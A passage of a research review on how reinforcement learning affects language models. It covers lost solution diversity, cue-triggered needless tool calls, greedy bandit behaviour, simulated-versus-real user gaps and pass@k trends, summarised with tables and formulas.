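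Each step of this method is provably equivalent to SFT on the correct paths that the model has just sampled. The model can therefore learn from correct paths that were not in the original data, but it cannot learn from a path that it never samples, however good that path is.

Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the variety of its answers kept falling. By the end of training, 100 sampled paths for each pair included only one distinct correct path. Accuracy on new pairs also declined as training continued.

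A second theorem explains why the decline does not stop at perfect accuracy. Once the model makes no wrong moves, every path it samples earns a reward of 1, and the updates still reinforce whichever paths it happens to sample. On average, the distance between the model's choices and an even spread over all valid next steps grows or stays the same.

This result does not apply directly to GRPO, which makes no reward-driven update when every rollout in a group is correct. Under GRPO, the model should therefore lose variety mostly while it is still making mistakes.

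A KL penalty preserved many different paths but limited accuracy on the training pairs, and a stronger penalty increased both effects. Wang, Shen and colleagues call the penalty a double-edged sword because it keeps an unlikely but valid step from disappearing, but also from becoming common.

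## Does the policy follow the cue, or only the frequency?

A language model can learn to follow a surface cue that is irrelevant to the task. In one experiment, a label resembling a web-index entry raised a model's rate of web searches on school mathematics problems from 0.9% to 40.1%. The frequency of searches in training cannot explain the rise, because the same model answered the same problems with and without the label. In other experiments that varied how often an action appeared in the prompt, small models tended to copy the most frequent action.

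### Why counting actions is not enough

Suppose that designers train a model on 500 factual questions, which all carry a tag, and 500 mathematics problems, which carry none. Web search helps only with the factual questions. Three very different policies would search equally often in training:

| Policy | Searches in training | Search rate, tagged mathematics | Search rate, untagged mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
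| Searches if the question is factual | 500 | 0% | 0% |
| Searches if the tag is present | 500 | 100% | 0% |
| Searches on a random half of all questions | 500 | 50% | 50% |

Counting searches separately for each type of question would identify the random policy. The other two policies behave identically on every training question and differ only on mathematics problems with the tag, which the training data lacks.

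A *counterfactual cue test* therefore gives the model each problem $x$ twice, with and without the tag, and subtracts one search rate from the other:

$$\Delta_{\text{search}}=\hat\pi(\text{search}\mid x,\text{tag})-\hat\pi(\text{search}\mid x)$$

A policy that searches only because searches were common in training will search equally often when only the cue is changed. Wang and colleagues did not test this on the shopping simulator in *Customer-R1*, so surface cues could still explain which buttons the simulator favoured.

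The untagged version is necessary because models make many needless tool calls even without the tag, and a researcher who looked only at tagged problems would wrongly blame the tag for all of them. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports an average of 0.93 unnecessary calls per question on questions that required no outside help. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls even on questions it could usually answer without tools.

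A tag can also affect a model that never saw it in training, because the tag's wording alone may suggest a tool. To find out what training added, researchers need to repeat the test on the untrained model and on a model trained without tags.

### A label that prompted web searches

*Spurious Tool Use* makes all of these comparisons. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct web search and a Python interpreter, then trained it with GRPO on 500 factual questions from Natural Questions and 500 difficult mathematics problems from DeepMath. The reward depended only on the final answer. Training lasted 30 steps of 64 questions each, about two passes over the data, with eight rollouts per question.

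In each run, the researchers added one cue to all the factual questions and left the mathematics problems unchanged. The three cues were a label imitating a web-index entry, a tag with the word "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of them determines whether a question requires a search. The researchers then tested the model on DeepMath and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that it had not seen in training.

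| Cue in training | Test | Searches with cue | Searches without cue | Difference in points | Same difference after training without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | +19.9 | −0.3 |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 | +1.4 |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | +7.7 | +1.0 |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | +20.1 | +1.4 |
| Answer instruction | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | +21.7 | +1.5 |
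| Answer instruction | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | +9.5 | +1.8 |

Before training, no cue changed the search rate by more than 0.4 points. Training on the same questions without cues also had little effect (last column). The model therefore learned the shortcut from seeing the cue paired with factual questions.

The cues differed in how well they carried over to new problems. The web-index label and the reference tag had more effect on GSM8K than on DeepMath, while the answer instruction had less. Differences between the test problems alone, such as everyday word problems looking more like factual questions, cannot explain both patterns.

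The researchers also varied how reliably the answer instruction indicated a factual question:

| Share of questions with the cue that were factual | Difference on DeepMath | Difference on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut appeared when the cue matched the tool in at least 80% of cases, but not at 70%. At 80%, one in five training questions with the cue was a mathematics problem, yet these counterexamples did not prevent the shortcut. This reward does not penalise a needless search as long as the final answer is right.

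The abrupt change between 70% and 80% is less certain than the shortcut itself. The researchers trained one model at each level and tested only this cue. They leave open whether the threshold applies to other cues or longer training.

### What the searches cost in accuracy

The number of needless searches poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. The web-index label increased searches the most but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on DeepMath and 1.4 on GSM8K. The reference tag lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 2.8 points, and the answer instruction lowered it by 8.6 and 11.8.

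Part of the loss from the answer instruction does not come from the learned shortcut. The model trained without cues also lost 5.2 points on DeepMath when the researchers added the instruction at test time, although it hardly searched more. On GSM8K it lost nothing, so the cue-trained model's 11.8-point loss there is more plausibly an effect of training with the cue.

A loss of one or two points in accuracy could easily be due to chance, because the same untrained model scored 58.2% on DeepMath without a cue in two of the comparisons and 55.0% in the third.

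The search rates are also hard to convert into numbers of affected problems. The paper describes them only as empirical tool-selection rates. All the accuracy figures are multiples of 0.2%, as expected from 500 test problems with one answer each, but several search rates are not, so they may be shares of the model's steps or averages over several attempts.

Monitoring accuracy alone would have missed most of the effect of the web-index label, because a model can search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. The training reward also fails to detect these ignored searches, so it does little to discourage them.

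### Did the shortcut require a well-learned tool?

Tags that resembled code had much less effect. The researchers repeated the experiment with the header of a Python notebook cell, the first line of a Python script and a tag with the word "code". They added these to the mathematics problems and tested whether the model then ran Python needlessly on factual questions from Natural Questions and a second dataset, 2Wiki. In a control experiment, they swapped the two kinds of cue.

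| Cue and training questions | Needless tool tested | Difference in points | Same difference after training without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-like cue, factual | Search on mathematics | +7.7 to +39.2 | −0.3 to +1.8 |
| Code-like cue, factual (swapped) | Search on mathematics | 0.0 to +3.5 | −2.2 to −0.1 |
| Code-like cue, mathematics | Python on factual questions | −0.3 to +5.2 | −0.7 to +5.3 |
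| Search-like cue, mathematics (swapped) | Python on factual questions | −1.2 to +2.2 | −3.0 to +3.2 |

The first line of a Python script raised Python calls on Natural Questions by 5.2 points in the model trained with the cue (third row), but also by 4.1 points in the model trained without cues and by 3.4 in the untrained model. The comparison with other models is necessary because it shows that training with the cue added about one point over training without cues.

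The researchers conclude that a cue becomes tied to a tool only if the model has learned to use that tool well. During training, accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. If the researchers are right, a more capable model could be more vulnerable to this kind of shortcut.

The evidence for this claim is weak because the experiment includes only one well-learned tool and one poorly learned tool. Any other difference between web search and Python could explain the result. The second swapped condition doesn't isolate the effect of competence either, because the tool was poorly learned and also didn't match the cue.

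"Competence" is also an ambiguous description of the difference. After training without cues, the model was about equally accurate on DeepMath (56.4%) and Natural Questions (55.2%). But its accuracy on Natural Questions had risen from 25.4%, while its accuracy on DeepMath had not improved.

GRPO provides a simpler explanation. It makes a tool call more probable when rollouts with the call score better than the others in their group. Searching probably earned a large advantage on factual questions, and the cue was present whenever it did. If running Python rarely improved the answer to a mathematics problem, training would have done little to reinforce Python calls, with or without a cue. The shortcut would then depend on how much the tool increased reward during training, and a model already skilled with a tool might not develop a shortcut. The paper does not report how often the model used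 Python on mathematics problems, which would help to test this explanation.

A better test would measure the shortcut at several points while the model learns to search, or train the model on mathematics problems where Python makes a clear difference. Either test would need several training runs with different random seeds. The researchers used one seed per run. There is still good evidence that the shortcut exists, because it appeared with three different cues and again when the answer instruction was 90% or 80% reliable.

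The swapped cues provide better evidence that the meaning of a cue matters. On the factual questions, code-like cues predicted the usefulness of search as reliably as search-like ones, and the model learned to search in both cases. Yet the largest effect of a code-like cue was 3.5 points, or 5.7 relative to the model trained without cues. The answer instruction fits this account less well because it does not mention searching. The researchers group it with the search-like cues because many systems that answer questions from retrieved documents use the same format.

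The training settings could also have affected the size of the shortcut. The researchers used neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. A KL penalty might have weakened the shortcut, since the original model almost never searched on mathematics problems. But the penalty would have applied only to the training questions, and in the main runs the cue appeared on factual questions. Its effect on mathematics problems with the cue is therefore hard to predict.

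### Penalising unnecessary calls

The researchers removed the shortcut by penalising unnecessary tool calls. Another model, GPT-5 Nano, judged from the question, the tool and the input to the tool whether a competent model could answer correctly without it. Each unnecessary call cost 0.5, while a correct answer earned 1:

$$r=r_{\text{answer}}-0.5\times(\text{number of unnecessary calls})$$

Under this reward, a correct answer with three unnecessary calls scores −0.5, less than a wrong answer with no calls. The penalty also gives GRPO a training signal when all the answers are correct. If one of eight correct rollouts contains an unnecessary search, its advantage is −2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of +0.38.

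After training with the penalty, the search rate on mathematics problems with a cue was at most 0.3%. In all six comparisons, accuracy on these problems was 1.8 to 10.2 points higher than after training with the cue alone.

It is less clear what the model learned instead. In these runs, the cue appeared only on factual questions during training, so the penalty never acted directly on the behaviour it removed. The model may have learned to decide from the question itself, or it may have almost stopped searching. Its results on factual questions would show which, but the paper reports the effect of the penalty only on mathematics.

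Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found that prompts intended to prevent unnecessary tool calls also suppressed necessary ones. The judge in *Spurious Tool Use* could have a similar effect if it treats a search as unnecessary whenever a competent model might produce the answer from memory.

### Copying the frequent action or choosing the best-paid one

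The cue test keeps frequency constant and changes the cue. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) instead changed the frequency of an action. It used *multi-armed bandits*, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The prompt describes a room with buttons of different colours and lists each button press so far with its payoff.

To separate frequency from payoff, the researchers generated short histories by pressing buttons at random, then repeated the last action up to 100 times. They sorted the model's next choice into three categories:

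- *Greedy*: the button with the best payoff so far.
- *Frequent*: the button that appears most often in the history, if another button has paid better.
- *Other*: any remaining button.

If the most frequent button also has the highest reward, choosing it counts as greedy. A choice therefore counts as frequent only when the model copied the most common action even though the prompt showed a better one.

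The smallest model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, made the frequent choice in 96% of cases. The version with 27 billion parameters did so in only 14% and mostly chose greedily. More repetitions also made the small model more certain of its next choice and the large one less certain.

"Frequency" here means how often an action occurs in the prompt, not in the training data. Both frequencies could affect a shopping simulator. The prompts in *Customer-R1* listed the shopper's earlier actions in the session, most of which were clicks, so a model that copied frequent actions from its prompt would click too often even if its training data were balanced. Editing the list while keeping the current page fixed would test whether the model does this.

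The models also tried few of the available options. Schmied and colleagues measured *action coverage*, the share of buttons that a model pressed at least once in 50 steps:

| Model and setting | Action coverage |
|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 10 buttons | 40% |
| 9 or 27 billion parameters, 10 buttons | 65% |
| All three sizes without written reasoning, 10 buttons | about 25% |
| Largest models, 20 buttons | 45% |

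Coverage hardly increased after the first ten steps. The conference version, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2026), reports that doubling the number of steps to 100 made no difference, and that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models have the same biases.

When the researchers labelled the options with numbers instead of colours, the largest model's coverage rose to almost 90% with ten options and 60% with twenty. The underlying problem was the same, so some of the apparent lack of exploration depends on wording.

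The largest model often chose greedily even after working out that another choice was better. The researchers asked it to apply the *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm, which adds a bonus to the average payoff of options with few trials and picks the highest total. According to the paper's text, the model identified the right option in 87% of steps, though the published breakdown adds up to 90%. It then chose the best option it had already tried in 64% of those steps and followed its own calculation in only 24%.

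Sun and colleagues describe a similar gap in tool use. They conclude that models have the information to tell whether they need a tool but often fail to use it when generating a call. Their method for closing the gap reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. A model that makes a needless call may therefore still be able to tell when the tool helps.

### When reinforcement learning widens the choice

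Reinforcement learning made the smallest Gemma model try more options. Schmied and colleagues trained it on the payoffs for 30,000 updates, with penalties for KL divergence and invalid actions. Its coverage rose by 12 points with ten buttons and by 13 with twenty. With ten buttons, coverage first fell and then recovered, so someone testing the model after 10,000 updates might have concluded that training narrowed the policy.

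Training also reduced copying. In prompts that repeated an action no more than ten times, frequent choices fell from 70% to 35% and "other" choices rose from 8% to 35%, so the greedy share can have risen only from about 22% to 30%. Copying remained common in prompts with many repetitions.

Training also lowered the model's *regret*, the reward it lost by not always choosing the best option. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75.

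An extra reward of 1 for each untried button raised coverage to 70%, from about 50% after ordinary training. This supports the view that the models explored little partly because the reward gave them too little incentive.

The difference between the bandit reward and a match reward helps explain the wider choice. Schmied and colleagues credited each action with the payoffs that followed it over the rest of the 50 steps, so pressing an unknown button could earn credit for a better choice later. In the shopping simulators, each prediction earned only the reward for matching one recorded step, so trying another action had no later benefit.

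Action coverage is also a narrower measure than the variety of a policy, because it counts only the different actions within one sequence. The researchers tested the model by always taking its most likely output. A policy that presses all ten buttons in the same order every time has full coverage but no variety between attempts. The result shows that reinforcement learning can bring neglected actions back into use, but not that it makes the policy match a human distribution.

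*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) supports the broader point that reward training can expand a policy's behaviour. In controlled sequence-generation experiments, a model learned behaviours that it almost never produced before training when the reward was sufficiently detailed and accurate. Random rewards over a broad range of prompts also increased entropy, but the model's abilities declined sharply, so a wider spread of outputs does not guarantee a better policy.

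Other bandit experiments found that training made models greedier. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on problems with five options and tested them for 300 steps. The table shows how often the seven-billion-parameter model chose the truly best option, how often it chose the one with the highest average reward so far, and in how many episodes it never returned to the best option after step 150.

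| Policy | Truly best option | Best average so far | Abandoned the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on payoffs | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Reinforcement learning to match UCB | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| SFT on UCB examples | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| UCB itself | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |

Average performance improved, but the trained models sometimes stopped choosing the best option permanently. With 64 test episodes, 9.4% is six episodes and 4.7% is three, and these counts are too small to show that the trained models abandon the best option more often than UCB does. The rise in greedy choices compared with the untrained model is much clearer. SFT also caused this rise, so reward training was not the only cause.

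These findings may be compatible with those of Schmied and colleagues, because a model can try every option once, which raises coverage, and choose greedily after that. The experiments also started from different models, and Chen and colleagues left out the KL penalty and replaced the full history with a summary of counts and averages.

The model trained to match UCB shows in detail how exploration can disappear. For an option with average payoff $Q$ that the player has tried $N$ times in $t$ steps, UCB calculates

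$$Q+C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

In 98% of its written reasoning, the trained model used a different formula:

$$Q+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(N+1)}{N}}$$

The bonus in the original formula grows over time, so UCB eventually returns to an option it has neglected. With $C=0.5$, the value used in training, the bonus for an option tried once rises from 0.76 after ten steps to 1.19 after 300. In the model's formula it stays at 0.42, so one unlucky payoff can rule out an option permanently.

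Early in training, the model had written the correct formula but made mistakes in the calculations. Chen and colleagues attribute the change partly to the training data, in which the many steps that reward a greedy choice outweigh the few that call for exploration.

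## How is lost diversity measured, and how widespread is it?

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model's correct solutions less varied. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) compared one model's correct solutions before and after such training and found less variety afterwards in 14 of 15 cases. But simulated users behave differently from real ones even when the simulator was not trained with a reward for the task, and some models are more varied than the people they imitate.

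How much variety a model seems to have lost also depends on the measure, because each common measure overlooks some failures:

| Measure | What it captures | A failure it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for each action type | Whether the policy finds the recorded exits, clicks and queries | Typing the same query every time |
| Distance between action distributions | Whether each action occurs as often as it should | Leaving as often as people do, but on the wrong pages |
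| Entropy | How widely the policy spreads its probability | Spreading it over the wrong actions |
| Pass@k | Whether at least one of k attempts is correct | Giving the same correct solution k times |
| Similarity between sampled texts | Whether outputs repeat one another | Producing varied outputs that are all wrong |

### The right totals at the wrong steps

A simple distance between two action distributions is *total variation*, the share of predictions that would have to change type for the totals to match:

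$$D_{\text{TV}}(p,\pi)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_a|p(a)-\pi(a)|$$

The next table applies it to the 902 test steps in *OPeRA*, where people clicked 786 times, typed 76 times and left 40 times. The random policy draws each action in exactly those proportions, regardless of the page. The partly observant policy correctly types or exits on 70% of the steps where people did so, and clicks on all the remaining steps.

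| Policy | Distance from shoppers | Correct type | Exits found | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in human proportions | 0% | 76.8% | about 2 of 40 | 33.3% |
| Always clicks | 12.9% | 87.1% | 0 of 40 | 31.0% |
| Partly observant | 3.9% | 96.1% | 28 of 40 | 87.5% |

The random policy matches the shoppers' distribution perfectly but misses almost every exit. The partly observant policy leaves too rarely, but it would be far more useful for finding the pages that drive customers away. Real models can have the same problem as the random policy. In *OPeRA*, GPT-4.1's predictions are only 3.7% away from the shoppers' distribution, but it missed 35 of the 40 exits.

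Matching the frequencies does not guarantee realistic sessions either. If the random policy ran on its own, it would leave within its first four actions about one time in six, unless a purchase ended the session first. The data contain no sessions that short because the researchers discarded them.

Researchers can rarely compare action distributions page by page, because a log usually records only one person's action for a given page and history. They therefore have to pool many pages to estimate how often each action occurs, and they need recall or F1 to check whether the actions come at the right moments.

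### Counting different correct answers

Entropy doesn't depend on which action has which probability. A policy that left in 87% of steps and clicked in 4% would have the same entropy as the shoppers' actions. For longer texts, entropy also counts two phrasings of the same answer as different outputs.

Another way to measure variety is the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent samples for the same prompt agree. For single actions, it is $\sum_a \pi(a)^2$. Its inverse is an effective number of options, which equals $K$ when $K$ options are equally likely. The effective number for the shoppers' overall distribution is about 1.3, because most actions are clicks.

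To measure diversity across whole answers, researchers must first decide when two answers count as the same. Comparing words can make a rephrased solution look new, while using another language model as a judge makes the result depend on that model. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid both problems with ModeBench, a set of tasks such as colouring a graph or writing Python code. A program checks whether each answer is correct and identifies which solution, or *mode*, it represents.

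They also show why pass@k and a count of distinct solutions can mislead. Let $P$ be the chance that an answer is correct, and $q_c$ the share of correct answers that use solution $c$. Then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-P)^k,\qquad \text{expected distinct solutions}=\sum_c\big[1-(1-Pq_c)^k\big]$$

Both rise as the model becomes more accurate, even if its correct answers become less varied. The researchers therefore calculate the chance that two correct answers use different solutions, which they call *pairwise correct-mode diversity*:

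$$\text{PCMD}=1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

Suppose one model is right 20% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly among five solutions. Another is right 90% of the time, but nine in ten of its correct answers use the same solution and the rest use a second one.

| Measure | Less accurate model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@8 | 83% | nearly 100% |
| Expected distinct solutions in 8 attempts | 1.39 | 1.53 |
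| PCMD | 0.80 | 0.18 |

The more accurate model finds slightly more solutions in eight attempts because it produces more correct answers, even though those answers are much more repetitive. PCMD does not account for accuracy, and researchers cannot calculate it for a model with too few correct answers.

### Simulated shoppers

Language models choose a different mix of shopping actions than people do, even without reinforcement learning on shopping data. In the ShopCART data, Lu and colleagues found that people searched an average of 2.82 times per session, more than seven times as often as they used filters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers prompted but did not train, tended to keep their first search term, use too many filters and buy too often.

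One shopper, for instance, searched for "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling. Claude predicted that the shopper would click a product in the results of the misspelled search. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained with SFT on shoppers' records predicted the corrected search. Overall, SFT also brought the model's mix of actions closer to the shoppers'.

Like the *OPeRA* researchers, Lu and colleagues suspect that training for task completion makes models buy too much, but they did not test this. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason through reinforcement learning, made much the same kinds of error as Claude. However, the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of that training.

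The researchers think such simulators may already be good enough for usability testing, which needs plausible behaviour overall. They advise against using the simulators to compare two versions of a page, since a small error in how often each action occurs could lead to choosing the worse version.

### Simulated chatbot users

The gap also appears outside shops. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 simulators of people who use a chatbot for coding or writing. They took 5,000 real conversations per task from WildChat, a public collection. For each one, they gave the simulator a description of the user's goal and let it talk to an assistant.

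Another language model then described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background information and responded to the assistant. The researchers converted these descriptions into vectors, sorted them into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each cluster. The table shows the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with their average and is zero when the two distributions are identical.

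| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| humanlm-opinion, a trained simulator | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b, a trained simulator | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

On coding, even the closest simulator is about nine times as far from real users as other real users are. UserLM-8b has the best result for writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Many simulators also resemble one another, and the divergence is below 0.10 in 30% of comparisons between them.

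The researchers also calculated forward KL, which penalises missing human behaviour, and reverse KL, which penalises behaviour that people rarely show. The two values were similar for most simulators, so these simulators both missed human behaviour and added behaviour that is rare in people. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed terse messages and blunt commands but added too many greetings, farewells and thanks.

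It is safer to use the published figures to rank simulators on one measure than to compare different measures. Under the standard definitions, a Jensen–Shannon divergence can be at most a quarter of the sum of the two KL divergences. For GPT-5.4 on coding, that limit is about 0.13, but the reported value is roughly twice as large, so the researchers probably smoothed or scaled the measures differently.

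The choice of which text to compare matters even more. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations instead of descriptions of behaviour, every simulator appeared close to real users, because the real and simulated conversations shared topics and vocabulary. The descriptions could introduce their own errors, but 15 people checked a sample of the clusters and, in 86.7% of cases, picked out the description that did not belong. Guessing would be right in 33% of cases.

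### How much of the simulation gap comes from reinforcement learning?

Neither study of simulators compares a model before and after reinforcement learning alone. In a preliminary test on writing, Mehri and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3.5-4B was closer to real users than the version its developers had trained further. That further training can include both SFT and reinforcement learning, so the result does not show which one widened the gap.

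Reinforcement learning does not always produce a poor simulator. Mehri and colleagues say humanlm-opinion's method uses reinforcement learning to match people's underlying reasoning. On coding, that model was almost exactly as close to real users as the best general-purpose models. *Customer-R1* directly tested training a simulator on reward alone, but without counts for the untrained model, it cannot show how many of the missing exits the reward caused.

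Simulators may also behave alike because they are given too little information about the people they imitate. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) left the simulator unchanged and repeatedly improved the written description of each user. A language model compared the real and simulated conversations and scored their fidelity out of 10. The average score rose from 3.41 to 4.93 after one revision and to 6.10 after ten.

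Some of that gain could have come from copying, because the model that wrote the descriptions had read the real conversations. But the researchers also report better simulations of the same users on new tasks and more variety across users. Missing information therefore explains at least part of the sameness.

### Do reward-trained models solve fewer problems?

In mathematics and programming, researchers can compare a model with its version from before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* found that the training did not raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, that the training could lower that chance.

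One study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, tested several Qwen2.5 models and one Llama model on mathematics. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

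Two problems are enough to show how the curves can cross. Suppose that training makes a model much more reliable on one problem but removes its small chance of solving the other:

| Model | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 55% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

With so many attempts, a base model could get some answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to school mathematics questions that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 questions it solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are less likely in programming, where a solution must pass several tests.

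Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what a model trained by current RLVR methods can do. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) supports this with a theoretical argument that RLVR mainly changes the probabilities of answers the model already samples, unless it has outside help in finding new ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossing for Qwen3-14B and calls the result decisive. But it tested only one checkpoint, on 30 problems, where the trained model's largest reported lead of 4.8 points amounts to fewer than two problems.

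### Losing old solutions while finding new ones

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k often falls but dispute what the fall means. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of mathematics problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

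They explain the fall by calculating how much a small increase in the success rate $p$ on one problem raises pass@k:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For $k=256$, this is about 198 when $p$ is 0.1%, but less than a trillionth when $p$ is 12.5%. Training on problems that the model solves in one of eight attempts therefore adds almost nothing to pass@256, although it can still narrow the policy.

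Chen and colleagues go too far in treating every problem with one success in eight rollouts as solved for this purpose. A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% will occasionally produce a success in a group of eight, yet its pass@256 is only about 23%, so training on it could still raise pass@256 considerably.

The researchers also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more of the previously solvable problems became unsolvable. The average can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve some new problems. Chance probably explains some of the changes in both directions, because a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

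Better evidence comes from an experiment that updated the model only on problems with no observed success. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would have learned nothing from these problems, but in the paper's formulation a wrong answer earns −1, so training could presumably still shift probability away from failed attempts.

Other results also suggest that the decline is not inevitable. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a trillion-parameter model's pass@1024 rose early in reinforcement learning and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept rising. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that teacher guidance can also extend what a model solves. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the wider debate unresolved.

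There is good evidence that common RLVR methods can lower pass@k at large $k$. The evidence that reinforcement learning cannot teach a model to solve anything new is much weaker, because a finite number of failed attempts cannot prove that the base model would never succeed.

### Fewer ways to solve the same problem

After training, a model can solve as many problems as before and still use fewer solutions to each one. ModeBench tests this directly. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement-learning methods on five kinds of task, using five random seeds for each combination. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. In the most extreme case, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, but only 22 afterwards.

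Because these comparisons use the same model before and after training, they are strong evidence that reinforcement learning reduced variety. They come from small models and tasks designed to have many solutions, so they do not show how large the loss would be in larger models or on other kinds of tasks.

The most capable models are also very repetitive on these tasks. The researchers sampled eight answers from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 128 graph-colouring problems. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the model produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. More attempts helped little, as about 500 attempts on the Python problems, which had several hundred solutions on average, found only one to four different solutions.

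All seven leading models tested had fewer than 1.5 effective solutions per problem. On the three easiest levels, these models answered 99.1% of questions correctly but had an average PCMD of 0.23. The most varied of the models with fewer than two billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.57, although it answered only 27.3% of its questions correctly. The researchers had no earlier versions of the leading models for comparison, so they could not tell how much of this repetition came from reinforcement learning.

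Sampling more randomly can reveal additional solutions, though it sometimes lowers accuracy. Combining answers from two models can also cover more solutions, because different models favour different ones. A low score therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, and does not prove that the model cannot produce other solutions.

### Better trajectories without better single actions

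When a model acts over many steps, reinforcement learning can raise pass@k even at large $k$. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after training on programming, tool calls, database queries and a grid game called FrozenLake. The trained models succeeded more often than their base models at every number of attempts shown.

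The advantage shrank when the researchers allowed fewer steps, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. To find out why, they put both versions of Qwen3-4B in the same situations and sampled 16 next actions from each. For programming, they scored each action by the share of tests the code passed. For FrozenLake, they calculated the value of each move assuming perfect play afterwards.

| Measure | Programming | FrozenLake |
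|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model chose better actions | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Base model's success when continuing after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model's success when continuing after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model was no better at choosing a typical next action, but it recovered better from mistakes. Its choices also improved relative to the base model's as a task went on. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331 while the quality of single actions fell by 0.097.

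These results may be compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, because a sequence can be very unlikely even if the base model often takes each action in it. If a task requires 20 correct actions and the model has a 50% chance of choosing each one, it completes the sequence about once in a million attempts. With a 90% chance, it completes the sequence about once in eight attempts. Training could therefore introduce no new actions and still produce successes that the base model would almost never reach in 128 attempts.

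Zhu and colleagues found some support for this explanation on another set of tasks, Terminal-Bench, where many of the trained model's actions were plausible under the base model. The base model's mean negative log-likelihood was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for its own. By the paper's formula, the trained model's actions were therefore about one seventh as likely as the base model's (using the geometric mean), a difference that compounds over a long task.

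The study measured success and the quality of actions, but not whether the trained model used a narrower range of actions. Pass@k can rise even if the model repeats one successful strategy, so the results do not show that reinforcement learning on long tasks preserves variety.

### Surveys, code and writing

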